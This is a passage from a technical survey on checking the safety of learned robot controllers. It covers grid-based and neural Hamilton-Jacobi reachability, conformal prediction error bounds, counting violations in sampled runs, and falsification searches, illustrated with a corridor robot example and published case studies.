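They solved the equation with two MATLAB toolboxes, helperOC and an older one for level-set methods. A level-set method stores V at the points of a grid and estimates p from the differences between neighbouring points. It evaluates the model and the controller at every point, updates V in short time steps, and takes the surface where V = 0 as the boundary of the tube. This surface can have any shape and can split or merge. The same solver computes the forward tube if it starts from the initial set and runs forwards in time.

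The main experiment simulated a ground robot whose state was its position in the plane and whose actions were its speed and direction. The robot started inside a circle of radius 0.7 around the origin and had to reach a circle of radius 0.5 around the point (6, 4.5). The room had two rectangular obstacles, centred at (1.5, 4.5) and (4, 1.5). Gupta and Hwang used the three models and error boxes described earlier, from 300, 600 and 1,000 transitions, and three controllers from each model, taken after 100, 300 and 600 training episodes. The training cost function penalised collisions.

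All nine forward tubes intersected the second obstacle and none intersected the first. Gupta and Hwang checked these results by computing forward tubes with the simulator's true dynamics, and the results matched in every case. This agreement is limited evidence for the method, because a method that rejected every controller would also have been right all nine times. No controller in the set was safe, so the experiment can't show whether the method would recognize a safe one. It also gives little information about how often the method would wrongly judge a controller safe, since that never happened here.

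The backward tubes provide a better test, because they had to separate safe starts from unsafe ones for each controller. Gupta and Hwang compared them with starts labelled by simulating random trajectories. The match was closest for the model trained on 300 transitions. With 600 transitions there was a small error, which they attribute to modelling uncertainty. With 1,000 transitions, the method correctly identified that the first controller had no safe starts, but there were again small errors for the other two controllers. They present the comparison in plots, without error rates, and do not state in the text whether the errors for the ground robot classed safe starts as unsafe or unsafe starts as safe.

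The share of safe starts showed no consistent trend with more data or longer training. More data narrows the error set, which makes the check more precise, but it does not necessarily make the controller steer further from the obstacle. Gupta and Hwang suggest several reasons why training may produce an unsafe controller despite the collision penalty, such as poorly chosen settings or an optimiser stuck in a local optimum. Each combination of data and training also had only one controller, so chance differences between controllers could have hidden a trend.

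The second experiment simulated an unmanned aircraft among buildings. The state was its position in three dimensions, and the actions were speed, heading and pitch. The aircraft had to fly from a box around the origin to another around (3.8, 4.5, 4.5), past two cylinders of radius 0.5 and height 6. Gupta and Hwang tested one controller, trained with a model fitted to 1,000 data points. Its forward tube intersected one of the cylinders. The safe part of the initial set computed from the backward tube was smaller than the one found by sampling, so the error here was on the cautious side.

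Neither experiment involved hardware. Both vehicles also had unusually simple states containing only position, so their speed and direction could change instantly, with no momentum to overcome. A real aircraft also needs coordinates for velocity and attitude, and each coordinate adds a dimension to the grid.

### Grid error

Gupta and Hwang's level-set method solves a differential equation on a grid, so the reachable tube it computes is approximate. They call the tube "exact" in contrast to methods that approximate curved sets by convex polyhedra. Their method does avoid that source of error, and the equation itself describes the tube exactly for the chosen model and error set. But Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, point out that grid-based solutions become exact only as the grid spacing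 approaches zero. On any actual grid, the computed tube may be too large in some places and too small in others. A tube that is too small can lead to a false-safe result even when the error set is valid.

Chen and Tomlin measured this error for two simulated quadrotors, one trying to cause a collision and the other trying to avoid it. The problem had four relative coordinates, and a formula gave the true boundary of the tube. Across about 24 million points on that boundary, the largest error was within one grid spacing and the average was roughly a tenth of a spacing. The error shrank as the grid became finer. These figures are for simple, smooth, hand-written equations, and a neural network controller whose action changes sharply between two grid points could cause larger errors.

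In Gupta and Hwang's room, the left edge of the initial set is 7.2 units from the right edge of the goal, so 100 grid points over that distance are about 0.07 apart. For the model trained on 300 transitions, their box allows an x error of at most 0.0034 per step. An error of one grid spacing therefore equals about 21 steps of the largest modelling error, all in the same direction. A carefully measured error set is of limited use with a grid this coarse.

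As a precaution, engineers can treat every state with V below some positive margin as unsafe. If l is a distance and V changes at a similar rate, one or two grid spacings is a reasonable rule of thumb for the margin. They can also halve the spacing to see how far the boundary moves.

Tabbara and colleagues obtain a guarantee by working with whole cells instead of points. For each cell, they compute a box that contains every state the system could reach from it in one step. The lowest value among the cells this box touches gives a lower bound on the original cell's value. If that bound is positive, the entire cell is safe. When there are finitely many actions, an upper bound identifies cells that are certainly unsafe. The algorithm splits the cells that neither bound can settle. They tested the algorithm on systems with up to five coordinates.

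The same idea works in the corridor if the box also includes the modelling errors. The result depends strongly on the width of the cells:

| Cell width | Starts proved safe |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | None |
| 0.01 | 0 to 0.42 |
| 0.001 | 0 to 0.456 |
| Exact calculation | 0 to 0.459 |

With wide grid cells, the calculation misses many safe starting states because it rounds in the cautious direction at every step. None of these results marks an unsafe state as safe, which an ordinary grid solver can't guarantee.

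### The cost of more coordinates

A grid needs points for every combination of coordinates. With 100 points per axis and four bytes per value, the requirements are:

| State coordinates | Grid points | Memory for one copy of V |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^4 | 40 kilobytes |
| 3 | 10^6 | 4 megabytes |
| 4 | 10^8 | 400 megabytes |
| 6 | 10^12 | 4 terabytes |
| 12 | 10^24 | 4 trillion terabytes |

Small problems can be solved quickly. Lin and colleagues took at most two seconds on a graphics card to solve one with three coordinates, 101 grid points per axis and a 20-second horizon. Chen and Tomlin put the practical limit at around five coordinates. Gupta and Hwang are more optimistic because their toolbox has handled problems with ten, which they consider enough for most physical systems. But a full ten-coordinate grid with 101 points per axis would have about 10^20 points, so such results depend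 on a much coarser grid or on special structure in the dynamics.

Chen and Tomlin's method uses such structure by solving a small problem for each group of coordinates that moves independently, then combining the answers. Their four-coordinate quadrotor problem separates into two problems with two coordinates each, which reduces the grid from 10^8 points to 20,000. This rarely helps with a learned model, because a typical network and the controller both take the whole state as input, so every coordinate may affect every other.

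*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), a tutorial overview, advises making the grid large enough to enclose both the target and the tube. For a learned model, this can extend the grid into regions with no data. The solver will use the model's predictions there without warning, so engineers should mark those regions as unsafe, as in the corridor example.

### Planners and estimated states

A grid solver needs only the controller's action at each grid point, so it can check a planner, which the set-propagation tools of the previous section cannot bound. Engineers run the planner once at every point and store its actions. If one run takes 10 milliseconds, a grid of a million points takes just under three hours on one processor, and a grid of 100 million takes almost twelve days. The solver has no data between the points, so the computed tube may be wrong where the planner's action changes abruptly.

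Lin and colleagues checked both kinds of controller for a simulated rover that steers around obstacles at 1 m/s. One was a planner whose actions they had stored on a grid, and the other was a neural network trained to imitate it. They also allowed for errors in the rover's estimate of its own state. If the true state is x and the estimate is x + e, the controller applies π(x + e), so the Hamiltonian becomes

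H = min over d and e of p · f(x, π(x + e), d).

For the stored planner, they found the minimum by listing all the actions within the range of possible estimates. For the neural network, they used alpha-beta-CROWN to bound the actions over that range and took the worst action within the bounds. The second approach is more cautious because the bounds may include actions that the network never chooses. Computing the bounds took about 30 minutes, compared with 20 seconds for solving the equation.

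When the rover's headlights were off, its position estimate could worsen by 0.1 m per second in each direction and its heading estimate by 0.02 radians per second. The network's backward tube was consistently larger than the planner's. Lin and colleagues attribute this partly to imperfect imitation and to loose bounds.

They also tried to find the planner's unsafe states by simulation, with 10,000 runs from each grid point and random estimation errors. The simulations missed many states that the Hamilton-Jacobi method had identified as unsafe, and for several of these the method produced a trajectory that ended in a collision. More simulation of the same kind would probably not have helped, because random errors tend to cancel and the estimates had already stabilized after a tenth of the runs. This also affects how to read Gupta and Hwang's comparison, since they too treated random trajectories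 as the truth.

In another case study, an aircraft taxied along a runway using a neural network that estimated its position and heading from camera images. The starting state passed the check on the assumption that the estimation errors stayed within bounds that covered 99.68% of the errors on simulated test images. With bounds wide enough to cover 99.7%, the same controller failed the check. These percentages apply to individual images and are not the probability of a safe run, since any of the many images in a run could produce an error outside the bounds.

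Lin and colleagues also compared their method with set propagation on a simpler version of the rover problem, with one obstacle and the same neural network for both methods. For set propagation they used NNV 2.0, a tool that uses star sets for the network and zonotopes for the motion. Its backward tube had 1.9 times the volume of theirs for a horizon of 0.5 seconds, and 3.2 times for 2.5 seconds. Most of this gap probably comes from wrapping, since NNV enclosed its sets in a new box at every step, but part of it may be grid error, because their grid points were 0.2 m apart along the rover's path. Although Lin and colleagues describe their result as sound, that guarantee covers only their bounds on the network's actions, not the grid solver that uses those bounds.

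### Neural value functions

For machines with more than about five coordinates, a neural network can replace the grid. In DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, the network takes a state and the remaining time and returns an estimate of V. Training samples random states and times, measures how far the estimate is from satisfying the differential equation (the residual), and adjusts the network to reduce it. The number of coordinates no longer determines how much memory is needed, but the residual never reaches zero everywhere.

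*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) explains that the sign of the residual matters for safety. A positive residual pushes the estimate above the true value, so the network may label an unsafe state as safe, whereas a negative one only makes the tube larger than necessary. DeepReach penalises both equally. ConDR builds the network so that its estimate can never exceed l, and trains it to keep the residual at or below −ε, for a chosen margin ε. Two further penalties stop the network from labelling every state as unsafe.

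Givens and colleagues prove that an exact solution with this margin lies below the true value by at most ε times the remaining time. They tested trained networks on a standard problem in which one aircraft tries to avoid another:

| Coordinates | Method | Unsafe states labelled safe | Safe states labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | DeepReach | 0.22% | 0.59% |
| 3 | ConDR | 0.09% | 0.71% |
| 6 | DeepReach | 1.23% | 0.32% |
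| 6 | ConDR | 0.06% | 0.65% |

ConDR labeled fewer unsafe states as safe, but a few more safe states as unsafe. The reference answer was itself a grid solution with 81 points per axis, and it was available for six coordinates only because the problem can be rewritten with three. Nobody could compute the true tube for a quadrotor with 13 coordinates, so the rate of false-safe labels there is unknown.

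The margin can also cover modelling error. If the true Hamiltonian H differs from the modelled one by at most ε, and the residual is at or below −ε everywhere, the learned tube still contains the true one. If the error in each component i of the dynamics is at most bᵢ, H changes by at most |p₁|b₁ + … + |p_n|b_n, so ε must be at least this sum at every state. When Givens and colleagues changed the speeds of both aircraft without giving the network the new speeds, the collision rate stayed about the same until the mismatch reached ε, and then increased.

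The condition on the residual has to hold everywhere, but training can check it only at sampled points. ConDR violated the inequalities that the proof requires at 1% to 3% of those points, compared with 25% to 52% for DeepReach, which is a large improvement but does not prove safety. With six coordinates, an aircraft that used ConDR to decide when to evade still collided in 2.1% of runs from safe starts against a simple pursuer, and in 7.8% against a learned one.

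Another weakness is that training on the residual can depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate. To address this, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, divide the horizon into slices and train a separate network for each, working back from the end. Each network fits values computed from simulated motion and the slice after it, and when two estimates are available it fits the lower one. They tested the method on systems with up to 40 coordinates. Their experiments showed that measures based on volume can miss errors at the boundary of the tube, because a thin strip of wrongly labelled states takes up little volume even though many of the controller's trajectories may pass through it.

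*HJ-Gauss* (2026) estimates values by random sampling and reports this uncertainty. It labels a state only if the estimated value is further from zero than an error bound E, and leaves the other states undetermined. With a chosen probability, all the labels it assigns are correct.

All these neural and sampling methods compute the tube for the best possible controller. To check a finished controller, engineers would have to put its action π(x) into the Hamiltonian, as for a grid. They can then treat the resulting safe region as a candidate and compute a forward tube from it by set propagation, using the full error set. In the corridor, the forward tube from starts between 0 and 0.459 ends at 0.9992, just short of the wall. If the forward computation is sound, its result holds even when the network that produced the candidate region was inaccurate.

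## Putting a probability on a violation

Forward and backward tubes both rely on an error bound that the real machine never exceeds, and engineers often cannot justify one. The corridor check passes only if every error stays below about 0.0018, which engineers cannot prove from a few hundred recorded transitions. Data can still support a claim about frequency, such as "at most 5% of runs will violate the constraint". Engineers can get such a claim by attaching a probability to the error bound and keeping the reachability calculation, or by running the whole closed loop many times and counting violations.

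### The rank argument

Conformal prediction bounds a new error by comparing it with old ones, without assuming that errors are normal or unbiased. Engineers first choose a score, which is a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse, such as the distance between the predicted and the real next state. They compute the score for K calibration cases and sort the results. For a chosen miscoverage α, the bound q is the p-th smallest score, where

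p = (K + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.

The survey by Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, proves that

P(new score ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. Given 19 calibration scores and one new score, each of the 20 is equally likely to be the largest. The new score therefore has a 1/20 chance of exceeding all the others, so the largest calibration score is a 95% upper bound on the new score.

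This argument requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but consecutive transitions in a run are not because each depends on the one before. Engineers therefore have to treat a whole run as one case. The calibration runs must also come from the same controller, distribution of starting states and machine as the new run.

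This last condition is awkward for a check before the first run, because it requires real runs of a controller that nobody has cleared yet. In the corridor example, engineers could run the robot in an open hall with tape marking the walls, since the walls don't affect how it moves. A substitute test is harder to find for a walking robot that might fall.

### How much calibration data it takes

If α is too small for the amount of data, p comes out larger than K and no finite bound exists. A finite bound needs

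K ≥ (1 − α)/α,

which is 19 cases for 5% miscoverage, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

Suppose engineers want all 50 steps of a run to stay within their bounds with 95% probability. The simplest method is a union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities of the steps. Each step can then leave its bounds with a probability of at most 0.1%, so the engineers need at least 999 calibration runs. Counting transitions instead of runs doesn't help, because each run supplies only one score for each step.

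The minimum number of calibration cases gives a weaker guarantee than it seems to. The probability 1 − α is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new runs, but engineers have only one calibration set. With 99 cases and α = 1%, about 37% of calibration sets produce a bound that covers less than 99% of new cases, and about 5% produce one that covers less than 97%. Lindemann and colleagues therefore also give a version in which, with confidence 1 − β over the calibration data, the bound covers at least a share 1 − α of new cases. Their simplest formula needs about 960 cases for 95% coverage with 99% confidence. For continuous scores, they also give the exact distribution of the coverage, which shows that 90 cases are enough if the largest score is used as the bound.

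### Scoring whole runs

The union bound is loose when errors within a run are related. If the robot carries a heavy load in 5% of its runs, and the load causes a large error at every step, the sum counts those runs once for each of the 50 steps. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) note in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* that the resulting bounds become too conservative to be practical over long horizons.

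A trajectory-level score avoids this by giving each run a single number, such as the largest one-step error in the run. A 95% bound on that number needs 19 runs instead of 999, and the bound can be used directly in a reachability calculation. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) use this score in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*. They point out that a safety proof needs the error bound to hold only along the trajectory the system follows, not at every possible state and action.

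Suppose the largest error in 19 open-hall runs of the corridor robot is 0.0015. With an error set of ±0.0015, the highest final offset in the forward tube is 0.996, which is short of the wall. A new run can therefore hit the wall only if one of its errors exceeds 0.0015, which has a probability of at most 5%.

Engineers can also score the accumulated error directly by starting the model and the machine in the same state and comparing them after each step. This gives a narrower band when errors partly cancel. If the corridor errors are independent with standard deviation σ, a worst-case calculation with a box of ±3σ allows for a final error of 37.7σ, but three standard deviations of the actual final error are only 12σ. However, the band holds only for the horizon and starting distribution used in calibration.

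Accumulated errors usually grow with time, so using the maximum error over all steps would give the first step the same wide band as the last. Cleaveland and colleagues multiply the error at each step by a weight before taking the maximum, and choose the weights to make the resulting bound as small as possible. They must choose the weights on separate runs, because tuning them on the calibration runs would break exchangeability.

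In other systems, the error depends more on the state than on time. Geng and colleagues studied errors in estimating the state from sensors, such as camera images that blur at high speed. They divided the state space into regions, used a genetic algorithm to place the boundaries, and gave each region its own error bound. With five regions and 1% miscoverage in each, the union bound has five terms instead of 50 and requires 99 runs instead of 999. On the mountain car and a tenth-scale racing car, this produced much smaller reachable sets than weights that vary over time. But both case studies used known equations of motion, so the bounds covered only the sensing error.

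### Average coverage and individual states

Conformal coverage is an average over states, but a reachable tube must cover every state in a set. Suppose engineers calibrate on single transitions, and 96% of these start near the centre of the corridor, with errors below 0.001. The other 4% start near the wall and have errors of 0.05. A 95% bound of 0.001 is valid for the mixture but fails for every transition near the wall, so a tube built with it would be too narrow where a collision is most likely.

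*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains that a method that makes no assumption about the distribution can achieve 95% coverage at each state separately only with intervals of infinite expected length, which are useless in practice. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes the same limit for inputs that vary continuously. As with the impossibility result for regions without data, engineers must either assume something about how errors vary between states or make a weaker claim.

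With the trajectory-level score, all the errors in a randomly chosen run belong to the error set with probability at least 1 − α, and the tube then contains that run. This guarantee is weaker than one that holds at every state in the tube. It bounds the share of runs that violate the constraint, but not the risk from a particular starting state.

The difference matters when engineers use a backward tube to select starts. Suppose the corridor's error set of ±0.02 comes from a trajectory-level score with α = 5%, and calibration starts were spread evenly from 0 to 0.6. The safe starts, those below 0.459, make up 76.5% of these. In the worst case, all the runs with errors outside the set begin in this range, so the violation probability for safe starts is at most 0.05/0.765, or 6.5%, rather than 5%. If operators use only starts between 0.40 and 0.459, about a tenth of the original range, the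 same calculation gives a bound of 51%. Engineers who restrict the starts should calibrate again with runs from those starts.

### Conformal reachability with a learned model

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, combine these ideas in a method for reinforcement learning controllers. They train a neural network to predict the next state, and train the controller with a penalty that encourages it to be verifiable. The check that follows treats the controller as fixed:

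1. Start the model and the system in the same state, run both under the controller, and record the distance between them at each step. Repeat this for the calibration runs.
2. Use conformal prediction to obtain a bound η_t on the distance at each step t, with miscoverage α for the whole run.
3. Draw N new starts. From each, run the model alone and place an interval of ±η_t around its prediction at step t.
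4. Count the share v of starts whose intervals never touch the unsafe set.

Step 3 is much cheaper than set propagation, because the model follows a single trajectory from each start and the check only has to test a small set around each predicted state. To extend the result from N starts to the whole starting distribution, Ma and colleagues subtract an allowance for sampling error from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can be from the true one. Their lower bound on the probability of a safe run is

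(v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) (1 − α)(1 − δ),

where δ is the chance that the allowance is too small.

The evaluation used 1,000 calibration runs and 2,000 new starts, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With these settings the bound cannot exceed 0.83 even if every start passes, so the best possible result allows violations in up to 17% of runs. This limit comes more from the settings than from the amount of data. An exact binomial calculation with α = 0.01 and δ = 0.001 would raise it to about 0.985 with the same number of runs, although the smaller α would widen the intervals, so fewer starts might pass.

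The theorem behind the bound assumes coverage for every fixed starting state, which conformal prediction does not provide. A small change removes the need for this assumption. A run can violate the constraint only if its start fails the test or the run leaves its intervals, so the violation probability is at most

(1 − x) + α,

where x is the probability that a random start passes. If x is 0.97 and α is 0.1, this gives 0.130, compared with 0.127 when the two probabilities are multiplied as in the theorem. The repair costs more when few starts pass. At x = 0.5 the bounds are 0.60 and 0.55.

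The seven test problems were a cartpole, lane following, a two-dimensional quadrotor, the same quadrotor with moving obstacles and a curved safety constraint, a three-dimensional quadrotor, and two standard simulated robots, CarGoal and HalfCheetah. CarGoal's controller receives 72 measurements, far more than a grid solver could handle. Ma and colleagues also applied the check to controllers from five other safe reinforcement learning methods. On the cartpole, none of these had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, or one second, while Ma and colleagues' controller kept a high verified probability of staying safe for at least 50 steps.

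Two of the other methods did well in verification because their drones stayed almost still, which made them almost useless for reaching a target. Ma and colleagues' controller had a similar verified probability but earned far more reward. It also rarely violated the constraints in simulations much longer than the verified horizon.

In most of the problems, the trajectory-level score gave nearly the same verified probability as the union bound, and in the two-dimensional quadrotor problem the union bound did better. Ma and colleagues attribute this to errors of similar size at all steps, which left little for the weights to improve. The ceiling may also have contributed, because narrowing intervals that are already far from any obstacle doesn't change how many starts pass.

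All seven "real" systems were simulators, so the experiments test the statistics but not the transfer to hardware. In *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2026) also combine conformal bounds with reachable sets, but they propagate whole sets of states. They learn a transformation of the state that makes the dynamics approximately linear, so the sets take little computation, and then enlarge the sets by the conformal error bound. They demonstrate this on a simulated swimmer with 28 state dimensions and a hopper with 11.

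### When the calibration runs come from another controller

Conformal bounds can fail badly when the controller changes after calibration. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give an example with one state x, which must stay at or above zero. The model predicts that an action u changes x at the rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the action moves x in the opposite direction from the prediction.

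The calibration controller always applies u = −0.3. From any start between 0 and 1, the true state increases, so every run is safe. The 90% bound on the model error along these runs is about 1.34. Engineers then add a safety margin of this size and design a new controller that satisfies the constraint under the model. At small x, the new controller pushes the model's state upwards with actions of up to 1.34. On the true system, the same actions push x downwards, and the state falls below zero within two seconds from every start. The larger actions also cause larger errors, and no run satisfies the 90% bound.

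The added margin caused the failure, even though the bound was correct for the controller that generated the data. The same problem arises if engineers add a run-time filter after calibration, or calibrate on data from the second-to-last controller. In traffic or among people, it can arise even when the robot's dynamics are well known. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) considers other agents that react to the controller, so making the controller more cautious changes the behaviour that engineers used to decide how cautious it should be.

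One of two corrections is to add an allowance M to the conformal bound, which works if no run's score can rise by more than M when the controller changes. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) uses this to enlarge the safety radius before each update. If the old corridor controller gave a 95% bound of 0.0012 and the new one could raise the largest error by at most 0.0005, the new bound would be 0.0017, which still passes.

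Finding M is the hard part. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the largest difference between the two controllers' actions by a factor that depends on Lipschitz constants of the true system and grows exponentially with the horizon. The other correction gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble those of the new controller. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), the quantities this requires are hard to evaluate in practice, particularly with many dimensions.

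### Counting violations in sampled runs

Engineers can skip the error bound altogether and count how often the closed loop violates the constraint. The 59 clean trials that rule out a 5% violation rate with 95% confidence are one case of a general rule. To show with confidence 1 − c that the violation probability is at most e, engineers need N independent runs without a violation, with (1 − e)^N at most c. Solving for N gives

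N ≥ ln(c)/ln(1 − e).

For e = 0.01 and c = 0.001, this is 688 runs.

| Largest violation probability, e | Runs for 95% confidence | Runs for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 135 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 688 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 69,075 |

Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra test runs, but establishing a smaller violation probability takes many more. At 99.9% confidence, it takes 688 runs without a violation to show that the probability is below 1% per run, and 69,075 to show that it is below 0.01%. At one run per minute, including the reset, the first test takes half a day and the second takes 48 days. A 1% risk per run is not small for a machine that people start often, since it gives a 63% chance of at least one violation over 100 independent runs.

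These numbers don't depend on how many coordinates the state has, whether the controller is a network or a planner, or how long the horizon is. In exchange for this generality, a violation probability gives no information about where the violations occur. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) shows how much more data it takes to recover the reachable set itself, so that every reachable state lies close to the estimate. A low-probability region can lie far from all the sampled endpoints and may contain the obstacle.

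For systems whose dynamics have Lipschitz constant L, they prove that in the worst case any estimator needs at least

(e^(LT) R / r)^n · ln(1/(2δ)) / 2^(n+1)

independent samples. Here e is the base of natural logarithms, n is the number of coordinates, T the horizon, R the radius of a ball with the same volume as the initial set, r the required accuracy and δ the allowed chance of failure. Take LT = 1, an accuracy of a tenth of R and δ = 0.05. The minimum is then about 213 samples with two coordinates, 7.3 million with six and 46 trillion with twelve.

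Statistical model checking means simulating a system many times, testing each run against a precisely stated requirement, and drawing a statistical conclusion about the probability that the requirement holds. The 688-run rule is its simplest form. Estimating a violation probability to within one percentage point at 99.9% confidence, whatever its value, takes about 38,000 runs under Hoeffding's inequality.

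A sequential test adjusts the number of runs as results arrive. Suppose engineers want to accept a controller whose violation probability is 1% or less and reject one at 2% or more, with about a 0.1% chance of error either way. Under Wald's test, they can accept after 681 runs without a violation, and each violation adds about 69 runs to the number required. They can reject a bad controller much sooner, for instance when ten of the first twelve runs violate a constraint.

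Engineers have to fix the stopping rule in advance. If they plan 688 runs, see one violation and continue until the results look acceptable, the stated confidence no longer holds. A plan that allows one violation from the start needs 920 runs to support the same claim.

### Searching for a violating run

Random runs rarely contain the worst combination of errors. Suppose the corridor robot starts at 0.5 and its errors are independent and evenly spread between −0.02 and 0.02. To cause a collision, the errors must add 0.186 to the robot's position. That is about four standard deviations of their combined effect, so fewer than one random run in 10,000 hits the wall, and a set of 688 runs from this start would almost certainly contain no collisions. But if every error is 0.02, the robot reaches 1.066, which is past the wall.

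In falsification, engineers search for such cases deliberately. They treat the starting state and the error at each step as adjustable, and use an optimiser to minimise the smallest distance to the unsafe set during the run. In the corridor, the distance shrinks whenever any error increases, so a simple search soon sets every error to 0.02. On a legged robot, contacts make the distance jump as the errors change, so an optimiser may settle on a run that only comes close to a violation.

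A search that finds no violation therefore doesn't prove the controller safe, because the optimiser may have missed a narrow set of dangerous starts or stopped too early. The search trials also can't be used to estimate the probability of a violation, because each trial depends on earlier ones and the trials don't represent the starts that operators will use. Even a thousand of them without a violation can't replace the 688 random runs.

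Targeted sampling can make better use of a limited number of samples. Liu and colleagues compared random starting points with an adversarial method that moves starting points towards places likely to extend the known reachable set. On a simulated robot arm with several links, the adversarial method needed fewer samples, but the number still rose steeply with each added dimension. Their theoretical minimum applies only to independent samples, so the evidence for the adversarial method is experimental.

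### One bound for all starts or one for each

Sampling from the whole initial set gives a violation probability averaged over starting states, which can hide large differences between them. In the corridor, suppose the model is exact but the steering fails independently at each step with probability 0.1. When it fails, the offset grows by a factor of 1.25 in that step instead of 1.05.

| Starting offset | Steering failures needed for a collision | Collision probability in ten steps |
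|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 0.2% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 26% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 65% |

If starts are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, the average collision probability is about 14%. For a robot that always starts at 0.6, it is almost five times as high. Dividing the initial set into regions and sampling each one separately narrows the gap between the average and the risk at a particular start, but each result is still an average over its region, and ten regions need ten times as many runs.

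Bacci and Parker, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculate a bound on the violation probability that holds for every starting state in a region. Their algorithm, MOSAIC, takes a known model of the machine, the probability of each kind of actuator fault, and a neural network controller that chooses from a finite list of actions. It divides the states into boxes and splits them until the controller chooses the same action everywhere in each box. For each of these boxes and each possible fault, it computes another box that contains all the next states.

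The boxes form a Markov decision process, a system whose next state depends partly on choices and partly on chance. The faults occur at random, with their given probabilities. It is unknown which piece of a box contains the true state, so the algorithm treats the piece as a choice and takes the worst one. It works back from the horizon to find the highest probability of reaching a failure state from each initial box. This is an upper bound on the true failure probability for every initial state in that box. If the bound is too high to be useful, the algorithm splits the box and calculates again.

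Bacci and Parker tested this on a pendulum and a cartpole, where the machine mistakenly repeated actions with probability 0.2. The method proved that failure was impossible within the horizon from some regions of starting states, and gave upper bounds on its probability from the others. But the horizon was only seven steps, and the pendulum calculation took about 50 minutes and produced about 225,000 boxes after refinement. The method also assumes that the model is exact apart from the faults. With a learned model, engineers would have to enlarge every successor box by the error set, which would loosen the bounds further.

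### What each probability is over

The methods attach probabilities to different things, and two results of "99%" may not be comparable.

| Result | What is random | Which starts it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal bound | Calibration runs and the new run, taken together | Average over the starting distribution |
| Conformal bound with separate confidence | Confidence: calibration runs. Coverage: the new run | Average over the starting distribution |
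| Ma and colleagues | Calibration runs, sampled starts and the new run | Average over the starting distribution |
| N simulated runs without a violation | Confidence: the N runs. Violation probability: the start and the simulated disturbances | Average over the starting distribution |
| Bacci and Parker | Actuator faults only | Every start in the region |

A probability estimated from simulated runs applies to the simulator. If the learned model overestimates tyre grip, increasing the number of clean runs from 688 to 69,075 only gives a more precise estimate of how the controller performs with too much grip. The probability also depends on how engineers choose to model disturbances. If they draw them independently at each step, the simulation leaves out a headwind that lasts for the whole run.

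Engineers can use a conformal bound to apply simulation results to the machine. They run the simulator and the machine from the same starting states and record the largest distance between each pair of runs at any step. From these distances they compute a bound m that a new pair will exceed with probability at most 5%. A new real run can then violate the constraint only if it drifts more than m from its simulated counterpart, or if the counterpart comes within m of the unsafe set. If 688 further simulated runs all stay more than m away from the unsafe set, the violation probability on the machine is at most 5% + 1%, or 6%. The 1% bound holds with 99.9% confidence over the draw of simulated runs, while the 5% is an average over the possible sets of real runs used to compute m.

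This takes only 19 real runs, but simulation cannot reduce the 5%. To reduce it to 0.1%, engineers need at least 999 real runs of the finished controller, under conditions where a violation does no harm. They also have to repeat the calibration if the machine or its surroundings change, for example when the tyres wear or the robot moves to a different floor.

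## Resolving an unsafe or undecided result

With errors of up to 0.02, the corridor check cannot clear starts between 0.459 and 0.6. Before engineers change anything, they need to know whether the cause is the controller, the error set or the set calculation.

### Finding a violating run and replaying it

A tube that touches the unsafe set does not supply a trajectory that gets there. According to *NeuralExplorer* (2020), falsification is the usual way to produce one. For a flagged start, the search has three steps:

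1. Run the falsification search described earlier, keeping every error within the error set D. If engineers have computed a backward tube, the worst errors from that calculation are a good first guess.
2. Replay the resulting run with the actual controller and the learned model.
3. Confirm that every error lies in D, that the run stays where D is valid until the violation, and that it enters the unsafe set.

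In the corridor, replaying the run from 0.5 with every error at 0.02 confirms the collision. The unsafe result therefore holds for the assumed error set, and a tighter set calculation cannot change it. If the search finds no violation, the result stays undecided.

The replay matters because many searches use a substitute for the closed loop. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) fits a network to recorded data, then uses adversarial attacks to search for inputs that make the network fail. A violation found in the fitted network may not occur in the original closed loop. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) points out that failures of a vision module in isolation do not determine whether the whole system is safe. A planner may offer no useful gradients, but the search method in *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario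 Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections* (2021) works even with unknown controllers, provided the dynamics are relatively simple.

The tube itself proves a violation if its entire set for some step lies in the unsafe set. Every run from the tube's starting states then violates the constraint, whichever of the allowed errors occur. This applies to tubes a test described in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026). That test reports a violation when the whole computed output set lies inside the unsafe region.

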